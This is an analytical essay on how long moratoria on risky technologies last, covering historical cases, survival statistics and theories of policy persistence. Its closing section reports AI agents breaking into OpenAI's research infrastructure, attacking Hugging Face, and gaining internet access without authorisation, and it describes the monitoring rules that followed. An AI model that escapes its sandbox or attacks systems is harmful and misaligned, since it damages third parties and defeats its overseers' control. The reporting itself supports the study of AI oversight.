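The best reply from supporters of the phase-out is that the promise to close reactors built the political coalition that paid for Germany's expansion of renewables. By 2023 German renewable plants were producing over 150 terawatt-hours a year more than in 2010, which exceeds the 141 that the reactors had generated, and coal power had roughly halved. If the supporters are right, Germany might have built fewer wind farms had it kept its reactors, and the economists' comparison, which holds renewables fixed, overstates the cost of the phase-out. Nobody can test this directly. Sweden and France kept most of their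 reactors and have far cleaner electricity than Germany, but their electricity was much cleaner to begin with.

Germany's law required nuclear reactors to close by 2022 but allows coal plants to run until 2038. Even people who wanted to phase out both can object to that order.

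## How long moratoria lasted across the cases

Germany's suspension of its oldest reactors lasted three and a half months before parliament made the closures permanent. California's moratorium on new reactors has lasted fifty years without anyone lifting it or turning it into a ban. Most other moratoria fall between these two in length.

### Four comparison cases

In autumn 1987 NIH asked for approval to test a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which surgeons would implant fetal tissue in a patient's brain. The assistant secretary for health refused. On 22 March 1988 he stopped federal funding for all transplant research using tissue from induced abortions until outside experts had considered the ethical, legal and scientific issues. NIH's *Report to Congress* (1999) recounts that the experts finished that December. They found the research acceptable if safeguards kept it separate from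 abortion, and an NIH advisory committee recommended lifting the moratorium.

Instead of lifting the moratorium on fetal tissue transplantation research after a nine-month review, the health secretary extended it indefinitely in November 1989. Congress passed a bill to overturn it, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill in June 1992. President Clinton lifted the moratorium two days after taking office, and wrote in *Memorandum on Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research* (1993) that it had "significantly hampered" work on several diseases. The moratorium had outlasted the review by four years.

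The restriction later returned in a wider form. HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) reports that the first Trump administration limited fetal tissue research in June 2019 and that President Joe Biden reversed the policy in 2021. On 22 January 2026, 33 years after Clinton's memorandum, NIH (2026) announced that it would fund no research using tissue from elective abortions and gave no end date.

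The European halt on new genetically modified crops is harder to date because the EU denied that it existed. The United States and Canada, which challenged it at the World Trade Organization, dated it from October 1998. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the WTO panel found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. But the panel was established in August 2003, so the halt may have continued after that.

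Approvals resumed on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission authorised imports of a pest-resistant sweet corn for ten years. Scott reported in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that a regulatory committee and the member states' ministers had both failed to reach a decision. New rules on labelling and tracing modified food had come into force a month earlier. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of BT 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* reported that the Commission thought these rules completed the safeguards the member states had asked for. The halt had lasted almost five years counted from June 1999, or about five years and seven months counted from October 1998. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal* records that some critics thought it had not really ended, since most applications were still stuck.

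The nuclear powers have tried two long pauses in testing. The first began in 1958 and ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests. The American halt that began in 1992 is still in force but is less secure than it was. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the military to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against a yearly UN resolution supporting the global halt, according to the Arms Control Association. A few days after the order, Trump's energy secretary said it meant tests of a weapon's other parts, without a nuclear explosion, as reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025).

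In March 2026 a senior State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what form any testing programme would take, and he did not rule out underground explosions. He also accused China and Russia of testing in secret, which both deny (The Straits Times, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*). On 1 October, Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States had used conventional explosives to learn how to detect such hidden tests. No American nuclear explosion is known to have followed Trump's order, so the halt counts as ongoing.

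The 1982 whaling moratorium is also ongoing. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters, but the remaining members have kept the moratorium.

### The durations compared

The table measures each halt from when it took effect until it ended, or until 1 December 2026 if it was still in force. A plus sign means that only the minimum length is known.

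| Moratorium | Start | Stated term | Exit condition | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, oldest reactors | March 2011 | 3 months | Safety review | 0.3 | Converted into permanent closure |
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | None | Hazards assessed or containment available | 0.6 | Graded rules |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Summer 1976 | 6 months | Local review | 0.6 | Lifted after the review |
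| H5N1 experiments | January 2012 | 60 days | None | 1.0 | Lifted by the researchers |
| Gain-of-function funding (second halt) | May 2025 | None; new policy due in 120 days | New policy in operation | 1.6+ | Ongoing |
| China, reactor approvals | March 2011 | None | Safety plan | 1.6 | Lifted when the plan was ready |
| Nuclear tests, three powers | Late 1958 | Duration of treaty talks | Test-ban treaty | 2.8 | Soviet Union resumed testing |
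| Gain-of-function funding (first halt) | October 2014 | None; policy expected in 2015 | New federal policy | 3.2 | Lifted after a review |
| US fetal tissue transplants | March 1988 | None | Expert review | 4.8 | New president |
| EU, modified crops | June 1999 | None | Labelling and tracing rules | 4.9 | Commission resumed approvals |
| California, human cloning | January 1998 | 5 years | Expert report | 5.0 | Converted into a ban |
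| Italy, new reactors | 1987 | 5 years | None | 5 | Expired |
| US fetal research | 1985 | Temporary; repeated in 1988 | Unclear | 8 | Repealed |
| Switzerland, new reactors | 1990 | 10 years | None | 10 | Expired |
| Dumping of low-level radioactive waste | 1983 | Until a report due in 1985 | Expert assessment | 10 | Converted into a ban |
| US budget rider on germline editing | December 2015 | 1 year | None | 11+ | Ongoing |
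| Switzerland, modified crops | November 2005 | 5 years | None | 21+ | Ongoing |
| Israel, cloning and germline change | December 1998 | 5 years | None | 25+ | In force until at least May 2024 |
| US nuclear tests | Autumn 1992 | 9 months | Later, a test-ban treaty in force | 34+ | Ongoing |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | Review by 1990 | Scientific reassessment | 40+ | Ongoing |
| California, new reactors | 1976 | None | Approved disposal of nuclear waste | 50+ | Ongoing |

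Choosing the rows required some judgement. The table includes the European halt, although it was only de facto, because governments had said what they were waiting for. It omits the collapse in American reactor orders because nobody announced it. It also omits Sweden's and Belgium's nuclear phase-outs, which legislators meant to be permanent, and bargains over trade or territory, such as the halt on mining in Antarctica. California represents all fourteen American states that restricted reactors.

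Ten of the 21 moratoria had a fixed term. Only three of those ended on schedule: the moratoria on new reactors in Italy and Switzerland and on cloning in California. The Cambridge moratorium ran about a month over. California replaced its moratorium with a ban, and nobody has built a reactor in Italy or Switzerland since theirs expired.

### Estimating duration when some cases are ongoing

The fourteen moratoria that have ended lasted about four years on average, and none lasted much more than ten. But that average leaves out those still in force, which include all the longest ones. Treating the ongoing cases as if they had ended on 1 December 2026 would also be wrong, since they may last much longer.

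Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. They usually solve it with a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates S(t), the share of cases that last longer than a time t:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which a case ends

Here n is the number of cases still under observation just before that time, and d is the number that end at that time. An ongoing case counts in n until the last time it was observed, then drops out without being counted in d. The estimate therefore takes into account that the case lasted at least that long.

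The following calculation is based on the table and is not a published result. All 21 moratoria are in force at the start. Germany's ends first, so the share that survives is 1 − 1/21, or 0.95. Two of the remaining 20 end at about seven months, which lowers the share to 0.95 × (1 − 2/20), or 0.86. The 2025 gain-of-function halt drops out of the calculation after almost nineteen months, about two weeks short of the length of China's freeze, so 16 cases are left instead of 17 when the Chinese freeze ends.

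The three conversions can be counted as ends, because each legally ended a moratorium, or as continuing restrictions, because the activity is still forbidden. The second count is more useful for finding out when people could resume the activity, and it keeps the German, Californian and radioactive-waste cases in the sample up to December 2026.

| Years since start | n, d (conversion is an end) | S(t) | n, d (conversion is persistence) | S(t) |
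|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21, 1 | 0.95 | 21, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 20, 2 | 0.86 | 21, 2 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 18, 1 | 0.81 | 19, 1 | 0.86 |
| 1.6 | 16, 1 | 0.76 | 17, 1 | 0.81 |
| 2.8 | 15, 1 | 0.71 | 16, 1 | 0.76 |
| 3.2 | 14, 1 | 0.66 | 15, 1 | 0.71 |
| 4.8 | 13, 1 | 0.61 | 14, 1 | 0.66 |
| 4.9 | 12, 1 | 0.56 | 13, 1 | 0.61 |
| 5.0 | 11, 2 | 0.46 | 12, 1 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 9, 1 | 0.40 | 11, 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 8, 2 | 0.30 | 10, 1 | 0.45 |

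If conversion counts as an end, half of the moratoria ended within five years, and 30 per cent lasted more than ten. If conversion counts as persistence, the share still persisting did not fall below half until ten years, and 45 per cent lasted longer. A stricter test would count a moratorium as over only if someone resumed the activity. The Italian and Swiss reactor moratoria would then also count as persisting, which would raise the share after ten years to 55 per cent.

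The choice of start date matters much less. Dating the European halt from October 1998 or the whaling halt from 1982 would leave all three ten-year figures unchanged.

The estimate stops falling after ten years because none of the older moratoria in the table has ended yet. There are few of them, so this doesn't mean that they will last forever. On the first count, only six remain after ten years, and only California's remains beyond about forty. If the table had a row for each of the fourteen states, the estimate would keep falling, since six of the states repealed their restrictions after decades.

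The figures are also imprecise. The 21 cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 30 per cent figure would run from about 10 to 50 per cent. Some of the cases are connected. The Fukushima accident led to both the German suspension and the Chinese freeze, and both American fetal research moratoria ended in 1993 under a new president.

### Are there two types?

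Matthew Barnett claimed that moratoria are either quickly lifted or later codified as indefinite bans. He counted the first gain-of-function funding pause as quick, so any moratorium lifted within about three years should belong to his first type. Five cases in the table fit that description: recombinant DNA, Cambridge, H5N1, China's freeze and that funding pause. The three moratoria that became indefinite bans belong to his second type.

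Eleven of the other thirteen cases fit neither type well:

- Five ended after about five to ten years without becoming bans. These are the two on fetal research, the European crop halt, and the reactor moratoria in Italy and Switzerland.
- Three survived through repeated renewal: the American budget rider, Israel's law and the Swiss crop moratorium.
- Three have continued for decades because nobody has met their conditions. These are the whaling moratorium, the American halt on nuclear tests and California's restriction on reactors.

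The remaining two cases are hard to classify. The second gain-of-function halt is too recent to judge. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which Barnett counted as one that became a ban, collapsed before the 1963 treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* reports that testing resumed "with alacrity".

Barnett could reply that the legal form is unimportant and that a moratorium renewed for 25 years is a ban in practice. This reasonable amendment would move six cases into his second type, so fourteen of the 21 would fit. It also weakens the claim, because "short or long" describes almost any set of durations unless few cases fall in the middle. Five cases in the table do, and lawmakers have also undone much longer restrictions, such as Belgium's nuclear phase-out and New Jersey's limits on reactors.

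This weakens his classification more than it weakens his concern about long moratoria. On either count, a substantial minority of the moratoria lasted more than ten years, and several of those had announced terms of five years or less.

### Existing collections of cases

At least three people or groups have collected cases of technological restraint with AI in mind. None set out to measure how long moratoria last, and the way they chose their cases would make that difficult.

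Matthijs Maas's survey on Verfassungsblog has the broadest scope, covering publicly documented cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that looked promising. Besides formal prohibitions, it includes nuclear-powered aircraft, a proposed Soviet computer network, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Maas grouped the cases by cause, such as government policy, cultural preference, infighting or concern about risk. This range helps show that restraint happens, but many of the cases are not moratoria. For example, the flying shuttle, a weaving device, took thousands of years to appear even though nobody had forbidden it, so its late arrival provides little evidence about how pauses end.

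AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then chose promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) lists three completed studies and eleven plausible cases that the group had not investigated.

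The three studies cover geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts dates all three cases of restraint as continuing to the present. This is unsurprising, since the search was for temptations that people resisted, but cases that haven't ended can't show how often restraint ends. Start dates are also uncertain. Geoengineering has two: 1974, when someone proposed it, and 2006, when a scientist broke the taboo on discussing it.

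AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises doubts about its own cases, mainly that it is unclear who could have profited from the technologies. Earlier Covid vaccines, for example, would have saved many lives but might not have earned the manufacturers much more. If the people who held back had little to gain, their restraint is weaker evidence of how companies that expect large profits would behave.

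Charlie Harrison looked for cases that resembled AI, in which a technology had strong commercial or geopolitical backing, opponents worried about large risks, and an active protest movement. He chose geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, ozone-depleting chemicals, and genetically modified crops, and spent only a few hours on each. He estimated that protests raised the probability of Europe's halt on genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points, and of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 points. These are informed guesses about what would have happened without the protests. He found at least one success in each of the six cases, so his review can show that protest sometimes works but not how often it fails.

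### Which cases people remember

All of these lists, including the 21 moratoria above, depend on what people remember and write about. A list of the moratoria in force today overrepresents long ones. Suppose that every year one government starts a moratorium that lasts a year and another starts one that lasts twenty. Half of the moratoria started are short, but at any given time one short moratorium and twenty long ones are in force.

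Fame probably has a different effect. People still discuss the recombinant DNA pause because it ended so quickly and Germany's suspension because it didn't end as announced. A halt that officials lift after five years without much drama is a poor example for either side of a debate. If such cases are easier to forget, that could help explain why Barnett saw only two types when working from a few familiar examples.

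Maas also thinks his survey may undercount restraint. Dangerous weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember, but a technology abandoned before anyone built it may survive only as a footnote. People who do come across it often assume it would never have worked, even if its developers stopped for another reason.

Proposals that nobody adopted are missing too. Examples include the four-year halt on research cloning that the President's Council on Bioethics recommended in 2002 and the five-year halt on germline editing that Eric Lander and his colleagues proposed in 2019. They have no duration, so they don't belong in a survival estimate, but leaving them out means the estimate covers only moratoria that had enough support to begin. That support may also have helped them last, in which case a moratorium that only just passed might end sooner than the table suggests.

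A researcher could get a better estimate by listing every moratorium bill introduced in a group of legislatures over several decades, noting which ones passed, and following each of those to its end. This would miss voluntary pauses such as the one in 1974, but it would include the short and forgotten cases that a list of famous examples leaves out.

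## Why temporary restrictions persist

Some of the long moratoria compared above may have lasted only because people kept wanting them. It is harder to tell whether a restriction tends to stay in force because it is already in place, even after the reasons for it have weakened.

### Evidence from close votes

Zachary Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, studied this question using American state referendums since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, comparing measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. All came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. A measure that wins 51 per cent of the vote is about as popular as one that wins 49, so the main difference between the two groups is that one became law. If laws simply followed public opinion, voters would repeal some of the winners and later pass some of the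 losers until measures in both groups were about equally likely to be law.

Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies and found that passing a measure raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to his abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Persistence in policy* (2023). In his own summary, *How long do policy changes matter*, he reports that just under 80 per cent of the measures that narrowly passed were in force a century later, against just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed measures passed within the first few decades, and after that the gap hardly closed.

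Measures probably persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Interest in an issue peaks around the vote and then fades, so few people bother to reopen it. Measures that had received more news coverage before the campaign, or that directly affected more people, persisted less. A measure's topic, political leaning and projected cost made little difference.

The estimate applies best to measures that could easily have passed or failed. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that the effect after a century was about 25 per cent smaller for policies with more than 55 per cent support, because more of those would have passed eventually anyway. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. He had too few cases to say much about any single field, and no journal had published the paper when he circulated it in 2023.

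The study is more relevant to restrictions with no end date, such as California's restriction on new reactors, than to those with sunset clauses. An ordinary state law stays in force until someone repeals it, but a law with a sunset clause should expire if ignored, unless renewal has become routine. The study is also relevant to repeals, such as Sweden's decision to allow replacement reactors, which passed by two votes and has held for sixteen years.

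### How people adapt to a restriction

An explanation of why policies last has to show how introducing a policy changes what people will do to keep it. Many people say policies last because those who benefit from them organise and lobby, but Coate and Morris, in *Policy Persistence* (1995 working paper, published 1999), pointed out that this is incomplete. If farmers are strong enough to defend a subsidy, they should have been strong enough to win it in the first place, so the fact that they already had it doesn't explain why it lasts.

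Their answer is that people spend money adapting to a policy and cannot get it back. In their model, a firm can work in either of two industries, and a policy makes one of them more profitable. A politician decides whether the policy continues, and will accept some loss to society in return for contributions from the firm. Suppose that the firm earns 10 in the ordinary industry, or 14 in the favoured one while the policy lasts, and that moving in either direction costs 2. (These figures are only an illustration.)

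- A firm still in the ordinary industry would gain 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 from the policy, so it would pay up to 2 to get it.
- A firm that has already moved would have to pay to move back if the policy ended. It would pay up to 14 − (10 − 2) = 6 to keep it.

A firm that has already moved will pay more to keep the policy than a firm that has not moved will pay to get it, and the difference is twice the moving cost. The politician also asks less of the firm that has moved, because ending the policy would force it into another expensive move. If the policy costs the public 12, and the politician will sacrifice two units of society's wealth to gain one for himself, he wants at least 5 from a firm that has not moved. That firm will offer only 2, so the policy fails. He wants only 3 from a firm that has moved, which is well below what that firm will pay, so the policy survives.

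The same sums apply to a moratorium if the "policy" is keeping an activity legal. A company with working laboratories would pay up to 6 to keep its activity legal. Once a moratorium has pushed it into other work, it would pay only 2 to make the activity legal again. A moratorium can therefore weaken its own opposition without changing anyone's mind. The American reactor industry's loss of suppliers and trained workers shows how far an industry's capacity can decline. Some people may also invest in the restriction itself. For example, Swiss farmers who sell their produce as free of genetic modification could lose an advantage if their neighbours began to grow modified crops.

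Coate and Morris acknowledge that their model assumes only the firm lobbies. If the public organised too, it could outbid the firm and end a policy that cost more than it was worth. The model also implies that policies should persist more where people have sunk more money into adapting, and that adaptation should have no effect on persistence where moving is free. Freitas-Groff found no sign that having a policy in place increased support for it over time. That counts against the theory as a general explanation of why laws last, but his sample mixed hundreds of policies, and adaptation could still matter for expensive technologies such as nuclear power.

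Coate and Morris (1999) show that voters may reject a policy that would help everyone for a while because they correctly expect it to outlast its usefulness. Someone who would accept a two-year moratorium may therefore vote against one scheduled for two years if they doubt it will end on time. A credible end date could win that person's support, though it might lose the support of people who hoped the moratorium would be permanent.

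### Voters who do not know whether they would gain

A restriction can also survive when most people would be better off without it, even if nobody has adapted to it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how this can happen with voters who are rational and do not mind risk. Their example, scaled up to 100 voters, goes like this:

1. A reform would give 60 people $20 each and cost the other 40 people $20 each. The total gain is $400.
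2. Forty of the winners know who they are, because they already work in the industry that will benefit.
3. The other 60 voters know that 20 of them will win and 40 will lose, but not which.
4. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose about $6.67 on average, and votes no.

The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have left 60 people better off. Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a bad reform. In a second example, everyone votes for a reform that leaves 70 per cent of them worse off. Those voters find out how the reform affects them and can repeal it, but voters who reject a good reform do not find out how it would have affected them. As a result, voters repeal bad reforms over time but keep rejecting good ones.

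Fernandez and Rodrik had trade policy in mind. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's firmest defender. A comment in the same journal, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), questioned how easily voters would reverse a mistake. People move into the activities a reform rewards, and may then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known the outcome in advance. This argument is similar to Coate and Morris's.

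Lifting an old moratorium can be hard because few people can tell whether they or their children will one day have a disease that a forbidden treatment would cure, whereas those who profit from the existing rules usually know it. Whether this uncertainty blocks a repeal depends on how likely and how large people think the benefit is, since even a small chance of a very large benefit may lead them to vote yes.

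### When waiting is worthwhile

Supporters of a moratorium often say it allows time to learn. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when that is a good reason to wait. If a step is irreversible, such as building on a wild area, taking it now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance, known as option value, can justify waiting even when the step looks worthwhile on present evidence.

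Suppose a technology has a 70 per cent chance of bringing a benefit worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of doing irreversible harm worth 150. Going ahead now has an expected value of 70 − 45 = 25. Now suppose waiting five years would cut the benefit to 90, because people would have less time to enjoy it.

- If those five years reveal which outcome to expect, society can go ahead only in the good case. The expected value is 0.7 × 90 = 63, so waiting is much better.
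- If they reveal nothing, society faces the same gamble for a smaller prize, worth 63 − 45 = 18. Waiting has cost it 7.

If r is the probability that waiting reveals the answer, waiting is worth 18 + 45r, which exceeds 25 only if r is above about 16 per cent. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even if the research will probably fail.

In the simple model, information arrives during the wait, for example from animal studies or another country's experience. But sometimes the forbidden activity is the main source of information, so the moratorium pushes r towards zero. Elizabeth Blackburn raised this objection to the proposed moratorium on research cloning in 2002, and Fernandez and Rodrik found the same problem with rejected reforms.

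The consequences are worse when the activity looks too dangerous to allow on present evidence. If the possible harm in the example were 300, going ahead would have an expected value of 70 − 90 = −20, and refusing would be correct. If the moratorium also prevented all learning, the estimate would still be negative at every later review. Legislators acting in good faith could renew the moratorium each time for the same sound reason, and the result would be a permanent ban even if they had wanted only to wait for evidence.

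Regulators can gather evidence during a moratorium by allowing a smaller or safer version of the activity, as NIH did with recombinant DNA and Switzerland does with field trials of modified crops. But laboratory work on embryos cannot fully show how an edited child would fare as an adult, and a trial is no help if it could cause the irreversible harm the moratorium is meant to prevent.

A moratorium may also have effects that are hard to reverse. If skilled people leave the field and companies close, society loses an option by waiting, just as it might by going ahead. Arrow and Fisher's argument then supports preserving those skills and companies during the moratorium, which few governments have tried to do.

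### What sunset clauses change

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, observes that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if legislators do nothing. As California's cloning committee recognised, this default determines which side has to win a vote, and blocking a repeal is almost always easier than passing a law. A sunset clause may also discourage opponents from seeking early repeal, since in the second year of a three-year law they can simply wait and try to block its renewal.

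Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially suitable for new and poorly understood risks. Legislators acting soon after a scare are likely to misjudge the danger, and an expiry date makes them reconsider it more calmly and with more evidence. Alexander Hamilton similarly defended the two-year limit on American army funding, saying it would oblige Congress to deliberate regularly on whether to keep an army. Gersen finds this benefit plausible but not certain, because legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law.

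His examples show that renewal is common but far from automatic:

- An English law of 1705 that first let honest bankrupts clear their debts had a three-year term. Parliament extended it several times, until 1732.
- Congress gave the 1978 law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, a five-year term. It renewed the law several times and then let it lapse.
- The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after its ten-year term, despite proposals to make it permanent.
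- Congress renewed most of the temporary surveillance and security powers in the Patriot Act in March 2006, after a three-month extension.

These examples do not establish a renewal rate, and such a rate would mean little across laws this different. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) is a better guide to individual cases. It argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply once the temporary one expires, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy. This fits the latest extension of the Swiss crop moratorium, which parliament passed mainly because the permanent law was not ready. The argument also suggests that anyone who wants a moratorium to end should have the rules that will follow it finished before it expires.

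Sunset clauses have had mixed success in making governments reconsider. From 1976 about half the American states passed laws that would close agencies or cancel regulations unless legislators renewed them after a review. Gersen reports that the reviews were expensive and that the idea soon fell out of favour. He cites the judge Guido Calabresi, who thought the laws had abolished only trivial rules that would probably have gone anyway. A recent statistical study is more favourable. Ryan Quandt, who co-wrote it, says in his summary, *The economic effects of sunset laws*, that these laws work best when people believe the expiry date and legislators actively choose to renew, and that otherwise the dates become symbolic.

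Kysar's *Lasting legislation* (2011) disputes Gersen's claim that expiry dates give legislators better information or more flexibility. Its main subject is American tax law, where the number of provisions with expiry dates rose from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred at the beginning of this century. It attributes much of this increase to budget rules that make a temporary tax cut look cheaper than a permanent one. Congress renewed several of the most important cuts at the end of 2010. Legislators who choose a short term to make a bill look cheap, or to get it passed, may never intend to reconsider it. The same can be true of moratoria. Israeli ministers, for example, kept a cloning law temporary partly to reassure scientists.

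*After the sunset*, a study of temporary laws, argues that they keep influencing behaviour after they expire, including behaviour that never depended on enforcement. This may partly explain why no utility rushed to build reactors in Switzerland when the country's moratorium ran out, although weak demand could also explain the delay.

### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose that legislators pass a five-year moratorium and renew it for another five years with probability p each time it expires. It is certain to last the first five years. It has a probability p of lasting a second five, p² of lasting a third, and so on. Its expected life in years is therefore:

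5 + 5p + 5p² + 5p³ + … = 5/(1 − p)

A moratorium with a five-year term must be renewed three times to last more than fifteen years. If the probability of renewal is p each time, the probability of three renewals is p³. The moratorium would then last more than ten years past its stated term, long enough to call it permanent for practical purposes.

| Chance of renewal each time (p) | Expected life | Chance of lasting more than 15 years |
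|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 13% |
| 0.8 | 25 years | 51% |
| 0.9 | 50 years | 73% |

Small changes in p, the chance that a measure is renewed each time it expires, matter most when p is already high. For a five-year measure, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds two and a half years to the expected life, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds twenty-five. Shorter terms help only if each renewal is a real decision. A one-year measure has an expected life of ten years if p is 0.9, but fifty if p is 0.98, the same as a five-year measure with a p of 0.9. A provision that drafters copy from one budget to the next, like the American rider on germline editing, could easily have a p that high.

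Five of the moratoria compared earlier had terms of four years or more. Excluding Israel's 2024 deadline, they have reached an expiry date twelve times. Governments renewed them nine times, made one permanent and let two lapse. This gives an average renewal probability (p) of 0.75, and an expected life of twenty years for a five-year moratorium, but the average does not describe any of the five. All nine renewals were of two laws, Israel's on cloning and Switzerland's on crops, and the other three moratoria were never renewed.

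Old moratoria can seem harder to end than new ones even if no individual moratorium has become harder to end, because those most likely to lapse have mostly done so already. Suppose half of all five-year moratoria have a 0.5 probability of renewal each time they expire, and the other half have a 0.9 probability. After four renewals, more than 90 per cent of the survivors will be from the second group.

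The chance of renewal, p, probably also changes as a moratorium ages. It may rise as companies and researchers leave the field, because fewer people remain to oppose renewal, and as the public loses interest. It may fall as the technology becomes more valuable or as other countries use it safely. These changes can affect a moratorium's expected life more than the starting value of p does. If p is 0.6 at the first expiry and rises by 0.1 at each one until it reaches 0.9, the expected life is about 27 years. If p starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 each time to 0.5, the expected life is about 19 years, even though the second moratorium was much more likely to be renewed at its first expiry.

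The American state restrictions on reactors had no expiry dates, but they seem to have been secure while utilities did not want to build reactors and to have become vulnerable once demand for electricity rose.

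## The pauses AI companies made in 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety rules, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. No major laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. The signatories had set a minimum length for the pause but had not specified who would decide when it could end.

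In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. The rewritten policy calls for a delay only while Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, so a rival could end the delay by catching up, even if the safeguards weren't ready.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI then halted parts of their work several times before the end of the year.

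| Company and activity | Trigger | Exit condition | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: release of Mythos | Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public | Not specified | February to June |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: release of new models | US government orders | Reversal of the orders | Over by late July |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Attack by its agents on another company; early evidence about a new model | Safer research environments, wider monitoring | Two weeks |
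| OpenAI: largest planned training run of this kind | The same | More evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations, riskier training environments | Probably break-ins by its models during tests | Not specified | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | Confidence in additional safeguards | 11 days |
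| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Not specified | Shelved in late September |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety | At least six weeks, ongoing |
| Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Risk of misuse | Better detection and prevention of misuse | Ongoing |

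### OpenAI's halts

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, had compromised its research infrastructure. They had also attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. That day OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models (the most capable ones) in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored some of this work under tighter controls and reviewed the rest case by case.

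On 18 August, OpenAI described two larger halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release. It was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. As reasons, it cited the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

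Neither halt covered the whole company. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, and OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research". The company had given no date for restarting the large run. It wanted more evidence of alignment first but did not specify how much. It ended the hold on 28 August.

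Graded rules replaced these halts, much as they had replaced the recombinant DNA moratorium. For models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra it monitors all tool use, and Astra work must also meet the strictest security standard. In mid-August many Astra projects were still waiting to move to environments that met this standard. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff who want to continue the activity have thirty minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise they are expected to pause it.

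OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, which gives the company a lasting reason to relax the rules. OpenAI wrote the rules and can loosen them without the public debate that NIH held before it changed the recombinant DNA guidelines.

Despite the new rules, another incident occurred on 20 September, when an internal research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

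OpenAI said in a 23 October post, quoted by The Tribune, that the pause lasted 11 days. A wire report carried by NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but 11 days before 1 October is 20 September, so the "2" is probably a typo for "20".

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, while this pause was still in force. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

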